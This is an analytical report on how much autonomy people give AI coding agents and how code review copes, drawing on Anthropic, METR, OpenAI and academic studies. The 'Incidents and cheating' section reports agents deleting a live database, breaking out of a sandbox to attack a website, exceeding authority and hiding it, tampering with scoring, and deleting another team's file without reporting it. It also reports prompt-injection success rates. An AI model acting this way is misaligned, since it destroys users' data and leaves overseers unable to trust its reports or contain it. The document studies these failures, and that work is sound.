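The second condition fails if people benefit from being asked. A supervisor may learn from the questions how reliable the agent is, or may like to decide. If the agent's switch raises Φ by 2 but lowers U by 3, the agent gains 2 and the human loses 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a supervisor who has a strong control premium or is still learning whether to trust the agent.

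A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same score, with deductions for unsafe actions, questions and oversight. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that helps one helps the other equally. The hard part is writing a score that correctly identifies unsafe actions and making sure the agent pursues it.

Overman and Bayati also prove weaker results for cases where the human's and agent's interests are only nearly aligned. If the agent's total value never differs from the human's by more than δ, the human gains whenever the agent gains more than 2δ by not asking. If each player's reward at every step differs from a shared reward by at most κ, the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. This limit can be too loose to be useful on long tasks. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it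 allows a loss of 40 points, compared with a 50-point penalty for an unsafe action in one of their experiments.

That experiment used a simulated agent that had learned to cross a grid before the researchers added lava to its usual route. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the pair avoided the lava completely and reached the goal. The agent asked and the human oversaw on about 28% of steps, down from about half at the start.

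A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant might, for example, give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Overman and Bayati trained one language model to act as the agent and another as the human. In the 30 scenarios they kept for testing, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

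These results show that two AI systems can learn when oversight is worthwhile if the score reflects the real risks. The results provide little evidence about human supervisors, because the researchers specified in advance which steps were risky, and oversight at those steps always prevented the unsafe action. A person may approve a bad action or overlook the question for several minutes, as the drone operators overlooked their aircraft.

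## How much freedom people give coding agents

The companies that run coding agents have the best records of how people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses millions of interactions to show how long agents work alone, how many users let them act without approval, and how often people step in.

For Claude Code, the agent in the invoice example, Anthropic has data on complete sessions, from the first request to the last. Anthropic also examined its public API, through which other companies build its models into their own products. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can see only single tool calls there, such as one file edit, and can't link them into sessions. For privacy reasons, nobody at Anthropic could read the conversations, so Claude classified them, for example by judging how complex a task was. Anthropic checked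 these judgements against internal data where it could.

| Measure | Start of the comparison | End of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, users with about 10 sessions | About 9%, more experienced users |
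| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |

A turn runs from when Claude Code starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and that figure hardly changed during the study. Almost all the growth in turn length was in the longest 1%, and the top row of the table describes only one turn in a thousand. These very long turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled within weeks, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

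Manual approval was still the default at the time, so the new users who auto-approved everything had chosen to do so. Now that auto mode is the default, the same percentages would be much weaker evidence of what users choose.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often. Both can be true because a developer who approves each action can refuse a bad command at the prompt, while one who has turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting.

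Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That may be right, but users can interrupt more often and still catch fewer errors than they did before. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns. A new user catches eight of the errors, six at prompts and two by interrupting, so she interrupts 2% of turns. An experienced user without prompts catches six, all by interrupting, so she interrupts 6% of turns.

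The switch away from prompts probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because users would then have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others, assuming both kinds of session had the same number of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, or have a better sense of when the agent needs help, as Anthropic suggests.

The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data on approvals and interruptions cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start, but even they left full auto-approval off in more than half of their sessions.

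On the public API, Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, as involving a person, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People therefore seem to supervise individual actions less on complex tasks, where errors are presumably more likely. This may be mainly because a complex task can involve too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

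Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It argues that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people's ability to monitor an agent and intervene matters more. But being able to intervene is little help to supervisors who don't notice the problem, as happened with many of the drone operators.

### When the agent stops to ask

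Claude Code also limits its own freedom by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Claude grouped the reasons Claude Code stopped itself and the reasons people interrupted it, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists the most common reasons.

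| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
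| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was a request for approval. In many of the others, the agent asked for something only the user could provide, such as a preference or a password. A supervisor could reduce these stops by writing a clearer request and setting up access beforehand, without weakening her control over the agent.

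The interruptions are a poor measure of the agent's errors, because at least 19% came from people who had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Some of those who took over may have accepted a worse expected result to keep control (a control premium), though anyone deploying code to customers has good reason to be careful.

Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is likely to go wrong. Anthropic warns against reading too much into this, because Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. The increase may also be too small. If errors were twenty times as common on the hardest tasks, twice as many questions would mean only a tenth as many questions per error. It would be better to test whether the agent goes wrong more often at points where it asks than where it carries on.

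### Do agents have less freedom than they can handle?

Anthropic thinks there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This would amount to over-control if four premises hold:

1. Coding agents can complete tasks that would take a skilled person hours.
2. In practice, agents work alone for much less time than their abilities allow.
3. The reason is that people restrict them, and not that most tasks are short.
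4. The benefits of giving agents more freedom would outweigh the additional harm.

Anthropic's data are mainly about how long agents work alone. Anthropic cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for estimates of agents' ability to do long tasks.

### What a time horizon measures

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

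When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

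A 50% horizon says little about how well an agent does when its supervisor needs it to be right almost every time. Anthropic's study cites a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the estimate as 4 hours 49 minutes, and adds that the horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes. METR's curve has roughly the form

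chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.58. At 95% success, the curve then gives a horizon of about two minutes. That is a rough extrapolation, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But it shows how a developer could sensibly check on an agent every few minutes even though its horizon is five hours.

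Failures also cluster in particular tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An essay by a METR employee, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A supervisor could leave the agent alone with those four for a whole working day if she could recognise them in advance. Otherwise, she has little reason to stop checking its work.

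METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a computer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The human times are for people new to the project, so an experienced employee might do the same work faster. In one of the November tasks that Newsroom America describes, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

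The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October, in real work by the company's researchers, its agents completed on their own 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If success falls steadily with each doubling of task length, the 50% horizon for this work is about two hours, less than half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, a model from the year before. The commentator Ramez Naam argues from such figures, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real work. The comparison between OpenAI's and METR's figures is rough, because OpenAI's covers whatever agents its staff used and counts only tasks that needed no help, while METR's is for a single model on a fixed set of tasks. The claim that agents can do hours of work is therefore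 well supported for clearly specified tasks with checkable results, but weaker for ordinary projects.

### Why most turns are short

The five-hour horizon and the 45-minute turn measure different things. The horizon is how long a task would take a person, while the turn is how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If Opus 4.5 was five times faster, it would finish a task at its horizon in about 58 minutes and do nearly four hours of human work in a 45-minute turn. The longest turns would then have been close to the model's 50% horizon. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

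The typical turn is still very short, but this may only reflect what people ask for. An agent that renames a function finishes within seconds, and more freedom wouldn't make the turn longer. Users interrupted fewer than one turn in ten, so most turns must have ended because the agent had finished or had a question. People may still delegate too little, though. A developer who distrusts the agent may give it only small pieces of a job, and each piece would look like a short, successful turn.

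Anthropic's best evidence that people hold agents back is that the longest turns grew steadily. It argues that if only capability mattered, their length should have jumped whenever a new model came out. The gradual increase suggests that some users were learning to trust abilities the agent already had. But users may also have adopted new models gradually, brought more ambitious projects, or benefited from improvements to Claude Code itself.

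There are signs of hesitation at OpenAI too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few users there seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them "more sparingly and hesitantly". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day by October, when the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. This growth suggests that many researchers had been using agents less than they later found worthwhile. But spending doesn't measure results, and the heaviest users may be wasting some of what they use.

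### Would more freedom be worth it?

An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a developer would need five hours for a task, worth $450 at the pay rate in the invoice example. Alternatively, she can spend half an hour, worth $45, on instructing an agent and checking its result, and redo the task if the agent has failed. With a 50% success rate, and if she notices every failure, the expected cost is

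$45 + 0.5 × $450 = $270

and she should delegate. Now suppose she notices only 70% of failures, and each one she misses costs $2,000. The expected cost becomes

$45 + 0.5 × 0.7 × $450 + 0.5 × 0.3 × $2,000 = $502.50

and she should do the task herself. Delegating pays as long as a missed failure costs less than $1,650. The horizon alone can't tell her which case she is in.

Anthropic's data suggest that most mistakes would be repairable. Of nearly a million tool calls on its public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example), and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. This is a reason to concentrate control on a few actions. However, Claude made these judgements from single tool calls, without seeing what they led to, and a few very harmful actions could outweigh the benefit of controlling all the others less.

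Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff intervened 39% less often per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So fewer interventions can go together with better results, but these figures don't show that staff had been intervening too much. Anthropic released new models during those months, and a better model gives people fewer errors to correct. The intervention figure is also an average over all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. To isolate the effect of intervening, Anthropic would have to give the same model the same tasks and vary only the amount of intervention.

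OpenAI's figures suggest that many interventions are useful. Over the six months to July 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that its agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex work. Some of these tasks might have succeeded anyway, but agents completed only 35% of such tasks on their own even in October, so it is unlikely that most of the steering was wasted.

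Both companies also sell coding agents and earn more when customers use them more, so independent data would be useful, particularly on failures. Both did, however, report results that don't help sales. The evidence makes it likely that some users give agents too little freedom on reversible, easily tested tasks, but it doesn't establish that people in general do.

### Incidents and cheating

The argument for caution rests partly on what agents have done with too much access. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database. If it had been working on a copy, its user could have left it alone at much less risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training to strengthen its safeguards. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a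 sandbox will prevent all damage, especially if the agent is good at finding security flaws.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its authority and tried to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified reports from users. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

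These collections can't give the error rate needed for the cost test, because they don't count the tasks that went well. But the user reports suggest how unevenly losses are spread across incidents. If each of the 121 severe incidents cost $50,000 and each of the 618 "significant" ones cost $500, the severe incidents would account for about 95% of the combined loss. A supervisor who knew which actions could cause severe harm could then prevent most of the damage while ignoring the great majority of incidents.

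Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, uses controlled tests to compare how often agents running on different models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

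The share of runs in which a model cheated ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figures for the two lowest-ranked models and for Anthropic's. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a supervisor can't tell how often a model cheats from which company made it.

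Cheating can also make an agent look more capable than it is. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. METR looks for cheating and corrects the scores before it publishes a time horizon. Few supervisors check their agents' successes that carefully, so they may come to trust an agent that cheats, and then give it more freedom, because of results it didn't really achieve.

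### Matching freedom to the model and the task

A developer should not expect Gray Swan's rates in her own work, which may offer fewer chances to cheat. Suppose her agents cheat a tenth as often as in the tests, and that checking a run costs $3.20 in total and catches 70% of the cheating, as in the invoice example. The table shows how much expected loss each check would prevent.

| Model | Cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests | Loss prevented if cheating costs $200 | Loss prevented if cheating costs $50,000 |
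|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $0.11 | $28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $0.57 | $144 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $1.12 | $280 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $2.60 | $651 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $7.13 | $1,782 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $8.79 | $2,198 |

When $200 is at stake, checking for cheating is worthwhile only for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the right amount of freedom depends on the model. At $50,000, it is worthwhile for every model. It would therefore be a mistake for a supervisor to relax her checks on a live database because she has switched to a more honest model. Reading every low-stakes run by GPT-6.2 Astra just to catch cheating, however, would waste her time.

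Cheating may be harder to catch than an honest mistake because the result can look like a success. If the check caught only a fifth of the cheating, and each case cost $200, paying $3.20 for the check wouldn't be worthwhile even with Gemini 3.8 Flash. She would do better to use a different model, or a test that the agent can't see or change.

Honest failures matter too, and they are much more common than cheating by the best models. How often agents fail also depends on the kind of work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single level of freedom for all three would probably be too strict for the monitoring or too loose for the code. The right level also depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that misses a warning in a training run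 could waste a lot of computing power, while a failed piece of code may do little harm if automated tests reject it.

An agent that reads emails or web pages may also encounter malicious instructions hidden in them. In Gray Swan's tests, such attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This risk hardly matters for the invoice bug, because the agent reads only the shop's own code. If the agent also read customers' complaints, the developer would have reason to choose a model that resists such attacks and to require her approval before the agent sends anything or accesses the live database.

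## Code review, delivery speed and adoption

Most teams still ask a person to review a coding agent's finished change, however much freedom the agent had while working. Agents have made writing changes faster, but people have no more time to read them. Review was expensive even before agents. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a figure from Google, where developers spend an average of about 60 minutes actively steering a change from the first request for review to submission. At the invoice developer's pay rate, that hour costs $90, not counting the reviewer's time, although part of the hour is spent fixing real problems.

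### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

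In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, 2.09 times as many. That increase reflects everything that changed at the company, not only AI, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while colleagues whose use of AI didn't change over those months go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect of AI is 1.30/1.10 = 1.18, an 18% increase. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and call it "staggered" when people start at different times, as they did here.

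In the main estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. This estimate assumes that without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. The trends matched in the months before adoption, but some developers may have changed how they worked in the same month they took up AI. The part that builds up with use is less certain, because productive people may simply use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

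Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. These figures don't measure the value of the additional code, but it was cheap to generate. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request, far less than the $90 worth of author time that a review takes at Google.

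### What happened to review

The company's number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

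| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated AI review | 19 | 260 |

People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though they reviewed a smaller share of the total. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

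Changes that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. This suggests that they were harder to discuss or that reviewers returned to them more slowly, but they may also have been more complex in ways that their size doesn't capture.

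Delays were longest for pull requests that received a human review with comments. Before the surge, 90% of these were finished within about 63 hours of the first recorded change. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, mainly because more of them were merged without human review.

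### Was the earlier review excessive?

Reverts, which undo changes already merged into the main code, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. They should have become more common if the missing human reviews had been catching many serious errors. Bug fixes were also no more common, relative to new features, after developers merged AI-authored changes than after they merged other changes. On this evidence, some of the company's earlier human reviews were unnecessary.

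That is a reasonable conclusion about some routine changes, but revert rates are not sensitive enough to support it for code review in general. About 21 in every 100 pull requests stopped getting human review. Suppose that one in 100 of those changes contained a defect that a person would have caught and that later forced a revert. The company's overall revert rate would rise by only 0.21 percentage points, which an improvement in the agents could easily hide. If each defect cost $10,000, reviewing those changes would have saved an average of $100 per change. A 15-minute review costs $22.50 at the invoice developer's pay rate, so dropping the reviews would have cost more than it saved.

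The company also replaced much of its human review with AI review, so the figures don't show what happens when code goes unreviewed. For many changes, AI review may now do the same job with less human effort. But in early 2025 it covered less than a fifth of pull requests and its reliability was harder to judge, so human review could have been sensible then even if it was wasteful a year later.

Some costs may not have appeared yet. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) summarises other studies in which developers kept agents' code less often than human code and changed it more afterwards. Another study it describes associates agent use with more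 complex code, which is harder to maintain, but developers rarely revert a change for that reason alone.

Approvals without comments may be a better place to look for waste. A change has to wait for each one, and the wait achieves nothing if the reviewer hasn't read the code. But a reviewer may also read a good change carefully and have nothing to say, so you can't tell from the number of comments whether they read it.

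Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, encountered the same difficulty in open-source projects. They compared the first and second halves of the reviewing histories of 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, comments per review fell by 22%. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had become less attentive under a growing workload. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as thoroughly.

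That argument is weak, because a reviewer who correctly learns that an agent makes fewer errors should also spend less effort checking it. Better code also gives her less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if it did. To tell inattention from justified trust, a team could occasionally insert a known defect into a pull request and record whether the reviewer finds it.

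Open-source projects may even have become stricter about having humans review agents' code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. However, whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. Much more of the agent's work looks independently reviewed if she counts as a reviewer.

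### What a team learns from review

Catching errors is only one purpose of review. Reviewers also learn how the code works, and junior developers learn from senior colleagues' comments. A company can lose these benefits without any increase in reverts.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to work out how such losses could build up. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, and used a language model to sort and label a sample of 3,100. From these they built a theory of how AI affects code review. One of its central claims is that shallow review is self-reinforcing, because reviewers who skim a change don't form a clear picture of how the code works, which makes them worse at judging the next change. The evidence is what practitioners wrote, including people who sell review tools, and Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a set of claims to test.

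If the claim is right, a review can be worth more than the error it catches today. In the invoice example, a check on the live database prevents $700 of expected loss if the reviewer catches 70% of errors, but only $500 if she no longer knows the code and catches 50%. A few careful reviews that keep her familiar with the code could therefore save more than they cost, even if none of them finds a defect. This is a reason to read some changes thoroughly, but not to approve every change at a glance.

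### Low-risk changes at Meta

Meta has tried to identify code changes that don't need human review. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the average change roughly doubled in length. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, attribute more than 80% of the growth to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period.

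Meta's answer is a system called RADAR. It excludes certain kinds of code, estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident, and has an AI model read the change. If the change passes these stages and automated tests, RADAR can merge it without a human reviewer. By the time of the paper, it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and led to production incidents a fiftieth as often.

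These differences mostly show that RADAR is good at picking safe changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would include the remaining 40%, so their incident rate would be less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if review had no effect. RADAR adds further filters, so selection could account for much of the fiftyfold gap.

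RADAR is meant to pick safe changes, and a very low incident rate leaves little for a human reviewer to prevent. But Adams and colleagues didn't estimate how many incidents human review would have prevented among these changes. Meta could find out by also sending human reviewers a random sample of the changes RADAR approves.

During the rollout, Meta also relaxed RADAR's risk limit from the safest 25% of code changes to the safest 50%. The published safety figures combine changes reviewed under both limits, so they show that the overall record remained good but not whether the looser limit let more errors through.

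### What reviewers report

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 people there who review code. Most respondents reported a heavier review burden, though not every aspect of review had got worse.

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Yes | The opposite |
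|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Reviews more often fall short of the thoroughness they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors are more often unable to explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews feel less like a chance to mentor | 62% | 19% |
| Review is less useful for understanding the code | 43% | 38% |

The last difference could be due to chance, so the survey gives only limited support to the fear that reviewers understand the code less well than before. In other answers, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions such as design and purpose. That could be an improvement if automated tools now catch the smaller errors. But some interviewees said they made this shift because they no longer had time to read everything.

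Of the respondents asked, 78% thought using AI for review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder. This suggests that faster reviewing hasn't been enough to offset the growth in code. AI review may still help, since the developers with the longest queues may be the ones who use it.

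When respondents chose the two most helpful measures they had seen, 27% picked an expectation that authors check their own work before requesting review, and 26% picked more information about the author's intent. Both measures move work from the reviewer to the author, who gains most from the agent's speed. An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) similarly complained that one developer's speed "can slow down the entire project team". If an agent saves its user 30 minutes but adds 40 minutes of work for a reviewer, the user will want to keep using it even though the team loses 10 minutes overall.

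These are all opinions and may not represent the whole company. Only about 9% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Most interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, and they were more negative than the survey respondents on several points. For example, interviewees complained that authors kept repeating mistakes, while survey respondents more often said that this had become less common.

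### From written code to released software

The time an agent saves matters less if its code waits for other work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this loss among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched developers who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They compared how each group's activity changed over the following 30 weeks.

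The estimates combine three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Activity | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
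| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. But developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, and they may have done so when they were about to be busy anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting increase in commits of about 23%. Even if that whole increase came from people adopting tools at busy times, it would explain only a small part of the 180%.

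They attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI hasn't sped up as much, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. With their estimated values, the growth in a stage's output is

(0.75/A³ + 0.25/H³)^(−1/3)

where A is the growth in the previous stage's output and H is the growth in human effort. If the previous stage doubles its output and people do no more work, this stage grows 1.43 times. With an unlimited supply from the previous stage, it would grow only 1.59 times. But if the previous stage doubles and people also put in 20% more effort, it grows 1.61 times. In this model, a modest increase in human capacity is worth more than any amount of extra code.

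The gap can't all be attributed to review. The model doesn't separate review from testing, design or decisions about what to release, and Demirer and colleagues call it highly stylised. Many GitHub developers work on their own projects and don't need a colleague's approval. Output can also grow without more releases, as when a developer still publishes one version a month but includes twice as many new features. The figure for releases also excludes any contribution from agents that work alone.

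Demand may be another limit, and faster review would not increase it. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps but no increase in the total use of apps during their first three months.

Some early evidence suggested that AI didn't even speed up the first stage. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) repeated the trial starting in August 2025. It estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten of the original developers (with an uncertainty range from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

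METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Each task had a 50% chance of being assigned to be done without AI, and some developers refused to take part on those terms. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Such tasks would have shown the largest savings. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

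### Do approval rules slow the adoption of agents?

Using AI is now normal in software development. He et al. cite a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI daily. But a developer can use AI every day and still delegate very little, so such surveys don't show how much firms trust agents to work alone.

At the company with the doubled output target, agents spread despite the review load. AI-authored pull requests rose from almost none to about 90% of the total, even as the queue for careful human review got slower. The company responded by reducing human review and kept using the agents. The order to double output had little immediate effect of its own. Output rose mainly as individual developers took up AI and gained experience with it. Conditions there were unusually favourable, with unlimited spending on AI tools and strong encouragement to use them. A bank or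 hospital might respond to the same queue by restricting the agents.

The METR trial also suggests that many developers need little persuasion to use AI. Some turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI. Any reluctance in their firms is more likely to come from managers, security teams or reviewers, who do less of the tedious work and bear more of the risk.

Firms and projects have adopted opposite rules on human code review. Newman and colleagues report that Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, requires human review of every pull request, while the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review the code. Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of practitioners' writings suggests that requiring human sign-off on everything causes delay, while requiring it only for risky changes speeds up the rest. This is plausible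 and fits how review queues behave when a reviewer is almost fully occupied. However, the evidence is practitioners' opinion about delay, and it doesn't measure how many agents a firm adopts or how much work it gives them.

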